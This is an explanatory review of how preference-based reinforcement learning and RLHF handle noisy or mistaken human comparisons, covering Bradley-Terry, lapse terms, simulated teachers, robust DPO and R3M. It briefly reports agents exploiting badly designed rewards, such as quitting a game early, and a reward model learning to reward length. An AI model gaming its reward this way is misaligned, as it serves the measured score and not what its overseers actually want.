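# Noisy and mistaken human answers in preference-based reinforcement learning: response models and their effect on learned rewards

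## How a program learns a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by having people compare examples of its behaviour and using a program to work out from their answers what to reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores what it has just done. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An engineer usually writes the formula for the reward, but in the preference-based method the program infers it from the comparisons.

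Writing a reward formula by hand is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and they collect cases in which agents exploited a badly designed reward, such as by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Someone who can't write the formula can often still tell which of two attempts went better. The survey traces preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from such comparisons, to two independent papers from 2011. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later, and researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

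People also answer wrongly. A program that learns from their answers therefore needs some assumption about when and how often this happens, even if its designers never state one. That assumption is the response model: the probability of each possible answer, given the rater's true reward and the options on the screen. (The rater is whoever answers the questions.)

### Once round the loop

The standard version of the procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. The program maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour by estimating what the rater wants.

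The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records its observations and actions. The program cuts this record into short segments, which last one to two seconds in the experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". In each preference query, it shows a rater two segments as video clips. The rater can choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The program stores a choice as a weight of 1 on the winner and 0 on the loser, stores a tie as one half each, and discards pairs that the rater could not compare. It then fits the reward model to all the answers so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the learned reward, and the program draws new pairs from the updated policy's behaviour.

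The parts run at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent learns. A wrong answer can also affect which clips the rater sees next, because it distorts the reward model, which distorts the policy.

To choose which pairs to show people, Christiano and colleagues train several reward models on different resamples of the human answers and select the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. They call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and in some tasks it made the results worse. It may also affect the rate of human error, since the selected pairs could well include many that people find hard to judge.

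### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit the reward model, the program has to turn a pair of scores into a prediction about the rater's answer. It adds up the rewards of the steps in each segment, which gives totals R(A) and R(B), and applies the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for extracting scores from paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(A) − R(B)]))

The two segments' total rewards affect the rater's answer only through the gap between them. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly that gap affects the answer. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either segment, and as β grows, the chance of picking the one with the lower total falls toward zero.

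If two segments have total rewards of 3 and 1 and β = 1, the predicted probability that the rater chooses the better segment is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. This probability falls to 0.73 with β = 0.5 and rises above 0.99 with β = 3. Shrinking the gap between the totals also lowers the probability. With totals of 3 and 2.8 and β = 1, it is about 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

Training then looks for the rewards that make the actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the stored pairs:

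loss = −Σ [w(A) · log P(A preferred) + w(B) · log P(B preferred)]

where w(A) and w(B) are the stored weights. In the example, an answer of A costs 0.13 (in natural logarithms) and an answer of B costs 2.13. So an unexpected answer pulls on the reward model much harder than an expected one, and the two pulls balance exactly when the unexpected answers turn up as often as the formula predicts.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the program uses the rater's mistakes to estimate how much better one option is than another. Suppose the rater sees the same pair a hundred times and picks A in 88 of them. The loss is then lowest when A's reward is about 2 higher than B's. If the rater picks A all hundred times, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the program learns that A is better but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and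 Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general result that comparisons with this kind of error narrow down the reward more than flawless comparisons would. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. If real raters err in some other way, the program will infer the wrong gaps from their mistakes.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form behind the logistic curve from a few axioms, mainly that the relative odds of two options should not depend on the other options available. The derivation needs at least three options. Nearly all preference queries offer only two, and in that case any rising function of the gap satisfies the axiom. Pitis also presents the axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose, not as a description of how people do choose. The logistic curve is therefore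 a convenient assumption for pairs, and experiments are needed to show whether human answers follow it.

### What the answers cannot settle

If we add 100 to both totals in the example, the rater compares 103 with 101. The gap is still 2, so the predicted probabilities do not change, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from any number of comparisons. Once β is fixed, adding the same constant to every total is the only change that leaves the probabilities the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for the softmax function, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case. Christiano and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero.

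Comparisons leave a constant added to every step's reward undetermined only if the segments are equally long. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two 25-step segments equally, so the predicted answers stay the same. If one segment has 25 steps and the other has 40, the difference between their totals changes by 15, which changes the predicted answers. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters could compare segments of any length, including a single step against an empty segment, unlimited answers at a known β would determine the reward of every step that can actually occur. The constant matters when an agent can end a run early, because a large enough increase in every step's reward makes it better to keep going, and a large enough decrease makes it better to stop.

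β raises a different problem. It appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the gap, so totals of 3 and 1 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as totals of 6 and 2 with β = 0.5, or 30 and 10 with β = 0.1. A careful rater who sees small differences and a careless rater who sees large ones produce identical data. As Pitis points out, a claim about the right β is empty until someone fixes the scale of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes it by requiring the weights that make up the reward to sum to one, after which sufficiently varied comparisons determine β as well. Christiano and colleagues simply leave β out, which amounts to setting it at 1 and letting the size of the learned reward absorb the rater's consistency.

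If two raters share one reward, we can measure the ratio of their β values, though not either value itself. For example, if one picks A 88% of the time and the other 73%, the formula gives β times the reward gap as 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The gap is the same for both, so the first rater's β is twice the second's whatever the scale of the reward.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a useful test of whether noisy answers spoil the learned reward. A response model passes if unlimited answers from it would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. Not knowing the reward's scale is acceptable under this test if the agent only maximises reward, because doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. A rater who follows Bradley-Terry with an unexpectedly low β therefore does limited harm. The program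 needs more answers and learns a flatter reward, but it still ranks outcomes correctly.

### The same procedure for language models

In RLHF for language models, a prompt replaces the situation and a written response replaces the segment. The model produces two responses to one prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the reward model learns a score for each response given the prompt. The probability that the rater picks the first response is again modeled as the logistic function of its score minus the other's, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes. Since raters compare only responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the predictions, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes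 that a reward model's raw score does not measure absolute quality.

Policy training differs in that the objective is the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the same language model before preference training. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the raters' answers are informative. It also makes the scale of the reward matter, because the result of training depends on the size of the reward relative to λ. If every reward were halved, as in effect happens with a less consistent rater, the model would stay closer to the reference model.

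Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so one can run the equation backwards and write the reward gap between two responses as λ times the difference in how far the policy has raised their log-probabilities above the reference. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The response model is still there, inside the loss, and so is everything it assumes about mistakes. (Papers on DPO generally write β for the weight called λ here. It is not the rater's rationality.)

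### Four things that go by the name of noise

Researchers use "noise" to mean at least four different things. Suppose the clips show a robot walking and their true totals are 3 and 1, as in the earlier example.

A slip is an error unrelated to the clips, such as when the rater looks away or presses the wrong key. Bradley-Terry fits slips badly because its error rate falls towards zero as the gap in reward between the clips widens, whereas people press wrong keys on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of these answers are right by luck, so predicted accuracy cannot exceed 95%, and the 0.88 in the example becomes 0.84.

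Bradley-Terry describes errors well when the two clips are almost equally good. If their total rewards are 2.1 and 2.0, the rater picks the better clip about 52% of the time at β = 1. The other 48% of answers can hardly be called mistakes, and a program that learned the wrong order would lose only 0.1 of reward.

A consistent misjudgement is much worse. Suppose the camera angle hides a stumble in the poorer clip, so the rater credits that clip with 3 points it does not deserve. The rater now compares a total of 3 for the better clip with 4 for the poorer one, and prefers the wrong clip 73% of the time. Asking the same rater again does not help, because the film still hides the stumble, and more answers only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order. Nobody can detect the error from the comparisons alone, because a rater whose true totals were 3 and 4 would answer in the same way. Zhao describes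 a related case in which the error is in the reward model rather than the raters' judgement. The raters correctly prefer long answers because the short ones on offer left out important caveats, but the reward model learns to reward length itself.

The remaining case is disagreement between people who want different things. Suppose 60 raters in 100 want a fast walk and choose A without hesitation, while 40 want a smooth one and choose B just as firmly, so nobody has made a mistake. Pooling their answers gives a 60:40 split, which under Bradley-Terry at β = 1 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4, or a close call. The program can distinguish this disagreement from a close call only if it keeps track of who gave which answer. Zhao warns against treating all such disagreement as logistic noise, since a reward model can predict held-out answers well on average and still be systematically wrong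 about a minority of raters.

Researchers disagree about wrong answers largely because they differ on which of these cases is typical. Some treat errors as random, and hold that a program can handle them by assuming a certain error rate and collecting enough answers. Others try to find the wrong labels in the data set and correct or remove them. A third group argues that errors follow patterns that depend on the options and the person, and that the response model has to represent those patterns for the learned reward to be correct. Still others prefer to reduce errors beforehand by changing the question, the display or the rater's instructions.

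## The view that wrong answers are chance slips

If wrong answers happen by chance, a program can learn from them without knowing why each one is wrong. People who compare the same two things twice often contradict themselves, so psychologists worked out much of the mathematics of such errors long before anyone trained an agent on comparisons.

### Thurstone's wavering impressions

In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two things observes the strength of each with some random error and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice.

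Thurstone's account leads to the same formula if the random errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Write a = exp(β·R(A)) and b = exp(β·R(B)). The rater's impression of A then falls below any level x with probability exp(−a·e^(−βx)), and the impression of B does so with probability exp(−b·e^(−βx)). The rater prefers A whenever A's impression lands at some level x and B's lands lower, so we add up over all levels:

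P(rater prefers A to B) = ∫ exp(−b·e^(−βx)) · βa·e^(−βx) · exp(−a·e^(−βx)) dx

= a/(a + b) · ∫ β(a + b)·e^(−βx) · exp(−(a + b)·e^(−βx)) dx

The last integral covers the whole of another Gumbel distribution, so it equals 1. That leaves a/(a + b), and dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)])), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, the standard deviation of the rater's impression of a clip is about 1.28/β, so halving β doubles the typical error.

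Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors. Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument from 1967 that connects the two choices. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its error is Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of them, the error follows an extreme-value distribution such as the Gumbel. The fitted models are usually very similar. With the spreads matched, a rater comparing clips with total rewards of 3 and 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time under the logistic rule and about 87% under the Gaussian one. The rules differ more on easy pairs. At a gap of 10, the logistic rule predicts one wrong answer in 22,000 and the Gaussian rule about one in 55 million, and both error rates are too low to be believable for a person pressing keys.

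Luce's axiom is the condition on relative odds that Pitis also uses, so it too places no constraint on answers when a query offers only two options. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a condition in 1955 that does apply to pairs, which is that odds must multiply along a chain. If the rater prefers A to B at odds of 7.4 to 1 (88%) and B to C at the same odds, the odds for A over C must be about 55 to 1, or 98.2%. Bradley-Terry is the only rule that satisfies this condition. Gaussian impressions would give 99.1%, so an experimenter would need many hundreds of answers on A and C to tell the rules apart. This small difference is a fair reason not to worry much about the exact curve, at least as long as chance impressions are the only source of error.

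### As random as performance allows

The logistic rule can also be derived from a limit on how well the rater performs, without a model of the rater's impressions. Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and attention settle for an option that is good enough. If we know only that a rater's choices fall short of the best option by s points of reward on average, many sets of choice probabilities are possible. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most random set, which is the logistic rule, because any other would add an assumption we have no evidence for.

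To find it, we maximise the entropy, −Σ p(i)·log p(i), over the options i. The probabilities must sum to 1, and the average reward, Σ p(i)·R(i), must equal the best reward minus s. Attaching a multiplier μ to the first constraint and β to the second, and setting the derivative for each p(i) to zero, gives

−log p(i) − 1 + μ + β·R(i) = 0

so p(i) is proportional to exp(β·R(i)). With two options this is again the Bradley-Terry formula, and the rationality parameter is the multiplier on performance. A rater who never falls short has an infinite β, and one who does worse than a coin has a negative β. For totals of 3 and 1, a coin loses 1 point on average, and a rater with β = 1 loses 0.24.

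For a single pair, this derivation adds nothing, because the average reward already fixes the one unknown probability. It becomes informative when a single performance level is set across many pairs. The most random rater with a given total loss has the same β on every pair, and so makes most errors where the reward gap is small and an error loses little reward. Someone who hits the wrong key equally often on easy and hard pairs doesn't fit this description. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice at all. The derivation is a good reason to start from the logistic rule when we know only a rater's average performance, but it isn't evidence that people's errors follow that rule.

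### Why chance errors cancel

Suppose a rater with β = 1 compares the clips with totals of 3 and 1 several times, and the answers are independent. A single answer is wrong 12% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong about 1.4% of the time.

Programs seldom repeat a pair, but fitting one reward model to all the pairs has a similar effect. In the simplest case, where each option has its own score, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A stray answer moves one win from one option to another, and the other answers outweigh it. A neural network gives similar segments similar rewards rather than scoring each one separately, so correct answers about similar walking clips help offset a slip on one of them.

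The share of wrong answers measures the size of the gap, so more answers also give a more precise estimate of that size. A hundred answers on the example pair estimate the gap of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3, and ten thousand answers reduce the error to about 0.03. The agent needs these sizes to make trade-offs. For example, ranking 3 above 1 and 1 above 0 does not determine whether a certain 1 is better than an even chance of 3 or 0.

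Slips that are unrelated to the clips also preserve the order. If the rater intends A with probability p and a slip reverses the intended answer with probability ε, the program records A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)·p. As long as ε is below one half, this is above one half exactly when p is. Slips do increase the number of answers needed. For close pairs, each answer carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as it would without slips, so a flip rate of 5% requires about 23% more answers and a flip rate of 10% about 56% more.

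All this depends on errors being independent and on the right answer being more likely than the wrong one. Both conditions fail when a camera angle hides a stumble from every rater.

### Contractors against a perfect rater

The best early evidence that people's errors are tolerable comes from Christiano and colleagues. They trained some agents on human answers, some on answers from a program that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward, and some directly on the true reward. Most of the human raters were contractors unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm. The instructions listed what counted as good behaviour in each task and told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip. Raters of Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Answers took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

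Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 error-free synthetic answers in eight simulated robotics tasks. Learning from 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward in every task. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as the synthetic ones and equally efficient, so a program might need up to twice as many of them. This is roughly what one would expect if people's errors were random noise.

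On Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent did clearly better when trained on human answers than on perfect ones. The instructions told the contractors to look first at whether the robot was upright and only then at its speed. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the agent learned less from it. Many of the contractors' answers presumably disagreed with the true reward and so would count as errors, yet training on them led the agent to score higher on that reward.

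For each of seven Atari games, the agents learned from 5,500 human answers. On most games, these worked as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. Human answers worked better than synthetic ones on Enduro, a racing game in which an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. Raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and so hard to judge. If so, treating the errors as chance slips may be a mistake, because confusing clips could lead many raters to the same wrong answer.

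The comparison cannot isolate the effect of human error. Christiano and colleagues list two other possible reasons for the gap on Atari: contractors on the same run may have judged by different standards, and they answered at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the answers on a narrow part of the game. Each human result also comes from a single training run, while the results it is compared with are averages of five runs for robotics and three for Atari. For two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short.

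### A 10% chance of a random answer

The plain Bradley-Terry formula leaves almost no room for slips on easy pairs, which is why Christiano and colleagues add their 10% chance of a random answer. With β = 1, the predicted probability becomes

P(rater prefers A to B) = 0.9 · 1/(1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])) + 0.05

The 10% is the lapse rate, equivalent to a 5% flip rate because a random answer is right half the time. Setting ε to 0.05 in the formula for reversed answers, ε + (1 − 2ε)·p, gives the same expression, 0.05 + 0.9·p. A lapse rate is always twice the equivalent flip rate, so papers that quote one or the other are easy to misread.

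The term changes how the program reacts when the rater picks the clip that the reward model scores lower. For such answers, the table gives the log-loss and the pull, which is how fast the loss falls as the program narrows the gap between the two scores.

| Gap in predicted reward | Loss, plain rule | Loss, with lapse term | Pull, plain rule | Pull, with lapse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
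| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

At a gap of 10, the plain rule gives a wrong answer a probability of about 0.000045, and one such answer adds 10 units of loss. With the lapse term, the probability cannot fall below 0.05, so the loss stops at about 3. More importantly, the loss is almost flat at this gap. Narrowing the gap would barely reduce it, because the lapse term already accounts for the answer as a random response, so the answer has little effect on the fit. On close pairs, the term makes little difference, and the program still learns from disagreements.

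Leaving out the error term distorts the learned gaps even with unlimited answers. Suppose a rater follows Bradley-Terry but hits the wrong key 5% of the time. If the model ignores these slips, the answers imply a gap of 1.7 when the true gap is 2, 2.8 when it is 5, and 2.9 when it is 10. The order is preserved, but the large gaps all shrink to about the same size. The gaps also no longer add up. If A beats B by 5 and B beats C by 5, then A beats C by 10, but the answers imply gaps of 2.8, 2.8 and 2.9. No set of total rewards fits all three, so the learned rewards can only approximate them.

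A lapse term also weakens correct answers that contradict a confident but mistaken reward model, because the program cannot distinguish them from slips. Suppose the agent discovers some useless behaviour that the model scores 10 points too high. Each time a rater rejects it, the answer pulls with a force of 0.0008, compared with 1 under the plain rule, so more than a thousand rejections would be needed to have the effect of one. Christiano and colleagues also penalise large weights in the reward network, which should make such extreme gaps rare.

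The 10% lapse term was one of several modifications that early experiments suggested would help, not a measurement. Later experiments removed components of the method one at a time, but they kept the lapse term and used synthetic answers without errors, so they don't show how much the term contributes.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Most research after 2017 tested new methods on perfect synthetic answers, which are quick and free. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called this unrealistic and built a benchmark around simulated teachers, programs that answer from a known reward but with deliberate errors. Given a pair of segments, every teacher discards the query if neither segment earns enough reward, declares a tie if the totals are close, and otherwise draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry formula. It then reverses the answer with probability ε. The perfect teacher,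 Oracle, has an infinite β and none of the other features. Each of the other teachers changes one of Oracle's settings.

| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs more often as the gap narrows |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, whatever the gap |
| Skip | Minimum total above zero | Declines to compare two poor segments |
| Equal | Tie threshold above zero | Calls close segments equal |
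| Myopic | Discount γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a segment, so they rise as the agent improves. If the policy earns 600 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment earns 30 on average and the threshold is 3. Equal declares a tie when the totals differ by less than 3, and Skip discards the pair when neither total reaches 3. Myopic multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every later step in the segment, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about two-thirds of the total weight.

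Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four tasks: making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and making a robot arm press a button and sweep an object into a hole. One algorithm, PrefPPO, is an updated version of the 2017 method. The other, PEBBLE, first has the agent explore a variety of behavior, so that the early queries show more than random twitching. It also rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

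On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip produced better agents than Oracle did, perhaps for the same reason that noisy answers are informative. Oracle only indicates which segment is better, whereas allowing ties also lets the learner detect when the gap between segments is small.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with the same set of teachers and published scores averaged over ten runs. A score of 1 means that the agent earned as much, averaged over all of training, as one trained on the true reward. They call Stoc "Noisy".

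| Task | Answers | Oracle | Mistake | Stoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Cheetah (running robot) | 500 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Button Press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The runs vary widely, with standard deviations of around 0.2 in most cells, so small differences mean little. On Walker, 1,000 answers from Mistake worked about as well as 500 from Oracle, which is the kind of gap the chance-error view predicts. On Sweep Into, the gap was much larger. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 answers nearly doubled the score with Oracle but raised it only from 0.22 to 0.26 with Mistake. Errors may eventually cancel in such a task, but few projects could collect enough answers for that to happen.

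Mistake usually did more harm than Stoc, and the lapse calculation suggests why. Stoc errs mainly on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Its error rate also varies between tasks because reward scales differ, and the same β of 1 makes a teacher almost perfect where rewards are large. Mistake errs on easy pairs as often as on hard ones, but the benchmark's reward models use the formula without a lapse term. PEBBLE keeps the learned reward for each step between −1 and 1, so the predicted totals of two 50-step segments can differ by up to 100. A single reversed answer on an easy pair can therefore have a very large effect on the learned reward. A flip rate of 10% is also equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%, twice what Christiano and colleagues assumed.

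Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which replaces the stored weights of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and found only marginal gains. They describe this as following the 2017 method. The numbers are the same, but smoothing changes the recorded answer, while the 2017 method's lapse term changes the predicted probability. Under smoothing, the loss for a wrong answer at a gap of 10 is 9.5, and its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.95, almost as large as under the plain rule. Smoothing also penalises large gaps when the answer is right. The negative result, which comes from five runs on Walker with 500 answers from Mistake, is therefore evidence against smoothing but doesn't test the lapse term.

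Sharing information better between pairs helped more. Metcalf and colleagues also trained the reward network to predict what happens next in the environment, so it could learn from everything the agent did, not only from the segments that raters compared. On Walker with 500 answers from Mistake, one version of this method scored 0.81, higher than plain PEBBLE with 500 perfect answers. The same version still did better with perfect answers, scoring 0.90.

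B-Pref is strong evidence against using the plain Bradley-Terry formula. It is weaker evidence against the chance-error view, because the two teachers that hurt performance both make random, independent errors, which a program could in principle handle by fitting β or ε to the teacher. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the algorithms no information about the type or degree of error, and they suggest that estimating these might make learning more efficient.

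Only Myopic errs systematically, by misjudging clips whose best moments come early. In the runs by Metcalf and colleagues, it did less harm than Mistake on Walker (0.67 with 500 answers) and Sweep Into (0.47 with 20,000). That is a mild test, because one second of steady walking looks much like the next, so a teacher who attends mainly to the end of the clip still sees a fair sample of it. In later tests, the error rate depended on features of the clips themselves.

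## The view that wrong answers are bad records to be corrected or removed

A rater who prefers clip A but presses the key for clip B leaves a false record. On the chance-error view, the program keeps that record and relies on other answers to outweigh it. Many researchers would rather remove or reverse false records during training.

Their case is strongest where there is little to outweigh the error. Programs seldom ask about the same pair twice, and a large neural network can fit a single answer whether it is right or wrong. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, cite evidence that networks learn general patterns first and memorise the errors in their training data later. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in the share of reversed answers can reduce a language model's win rate by 30%. (The win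 rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a reference model, usually the same model before preference training.)

All the methods in this section assume that each query has a correct answer, which the recorded answer either matches or contradicts. They differ in the information they need to tell correct records from wrong ones.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

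Suppose that a share ε of the records are the reverse of the correct answer, that the errors have nothing to do with the options, and that we know ε. Two variants of DPO use this knowledge. Xu and colleagues attribute conservative DPO to a 2023 note by Mitchell and robust DPO to a 2024 paper by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan. If p is the predicted probability that the recorded winner is the better response, the losses for one record are

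plain DPO: −log p

conservative DPO: −(1 − ε)·log p − ε·log(1 − p)

robust DPO: [−(1 − ε)·log p + ε·log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO is label smoothing. With ε = 0.2, it treats each record as 80% support for the recorded winner and 20% for the loser. The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, a reward gap of 1.39, so no single record can push the gap beyond that.

Robust DPO subtracts the second term where conservative DPO adds it. At ε = 0.2, the loss for the recorded answer has a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the loss for the opposite answer has a weight of −0.2/0.6, or −0.33. The negative weight cancels the effect of the false records on average. To see this, suppose A is the correct answer, and write L(A) and L(B) for the plain losses of a record of A and a record of B. The record is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

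(1 − ε)·[(1 − ε)·L(A) − ε·L(B)]/(1 − 2ε) + ε·[(1 − ε)·L(B) − ε·L(A)]/(1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]·L(A)/(1 − 2ε)

= L(A)

The terms in L(B) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. With enough answers, training on the flawed records therefore leads to the same rewards as training on correct ones. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version, in which the error rate can differ from record to record and between the two directions of error.

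The two corrections have very different effects on the running example, where the true gap is 2 and an undisturbed rater with β = 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time. If one record in five is reversed, the better clip wins only 73% of the time. With unlimited answers, the program would learn these gaps:

| Loss | Assumed ε | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 0.99 |
| Conservative | 0.2 | 0.56 |
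| Robust | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| Robust | 0.2 | 2.00 |
| Robust | 0.3 | grows without limit |

Conservative DPO moves the gap further from the truth because it adds more error to data that already contain some. It is better at limiting overconfidence than at correcting the gap. Robust DPO recovers the gap exactly if ε is right. If our guess for ε is too low, some of the distortion remains. If we guess 0.3, the implied probability that the rater picks the better clip is 107%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum.

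The correction also magnifies chance variation. The two weights grow to 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4, and to 25.5 and −24.5 at ε = 0.49, so a few unlucky records can change the result substantially. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. No correction could help at that point, because half the records are reversed and the answers carry no information.

Robust DPO has a further problem even when ε is modest and correct. Xu and colleagues show that it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every record on the gap. At ε = 0.2 the extra pull is 0.33, and it persists even when the model already predicts the record with near certainty. In theory, false records on the same pair balance this by pulling in the other direction, but most pairs have only one record.

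Xu and colleagues tested both variants on Pythia-1B, a small language model, after reversing some of the answers in two data sets. With 20% reversed in HH_Golden, a set of dialogues, plain DPO had a win rate of 30%, conservative DPO 62% and robust DPO 54%. With 40% reversed in UltraFeedback, a set of responses to varied prompts, robust DPO picked the better response in a clean test set 48% of the time, compared with 52% for plain DPO. The test was hard for both variants because they assume a uniform rate of reversal, whereas these reversals depended on features of the pair. Xu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

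### A free offset for each answer

If we don't know the flip rate but expect false records to be rare, we can let the fit decide which ones they are. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method called R3M. Each answer gets its own offset, δ, which the program adds to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(recorded answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(winner) − R(loser) + δ]))

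A large enough offset can explain any answer without changing the rewards, so R3M adds a penalty of c·|δ| to each answer's loss. Penalising the absolute size leaves many offsets at exactly zero, as in the lasso, a standard statistical method for picking out a few important variables. For given rewards, the best offset is

δ = max(log(1/c − 1) − [R(winner) − R(loser)], 0)

With c = 0.2, log(1/c − 1) is 1.39. If the reward model scores the recorded winner more than 1.39 above the loser, the offset is zero. Otherwise, the offset is 1.39 minus the winner's score advantage over the loser. If the recorded winner scores 10 points below the loser, the offset is 11.39.

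Once an answer's offset is nonzero, the size of its loss gradient with respect to the reward gap is exactly c, however strongly the answer and the reward model disagree. R3M is therefore equivalent to capping each answer's gradient at c. This cap is safer than the lapse term of Christiano and colleagues when the reward model is confidently wrong. If the model predicts a gap of 10 in the wrong direction, a thousand correct answers that contradict it have a combined gradient of 200 under R3M (at c = 0.2) and only 0.8 with the lapse term.

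Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the learned rewards in a simplified setting, with a finite number of prompts and responses, a separate score for each combination, and limits on the size of the rewards and offsets. With n answers, d scores to learn and s false records, the squared error is at most a constant times s/n plus another constant times d/n. If s is no larger than d, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data. With 1,000 scores and 100,000 answers, this allows 1,000 false records, or 1%. For the bound to shrink to zero, the number of false records must grow more slowly than the number of answers. It doesn't shrink to zero with a steady flip rate of 10%, because s/n stays at 0.1 however many answers are collected.

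The theorem's proof sets the penalty at 1 for each unit of offset, but a unit of offset always lowers an answer's loss by less than 1. The best offset at that penalty is therefore always zero, and R3M becomes ordinary training. So the theorem shows that a few false records do little harm in this setting, but it doesn't show that the offsets remove them. Evidence for the offsets has to come from experiments, which use a smaller penalty.

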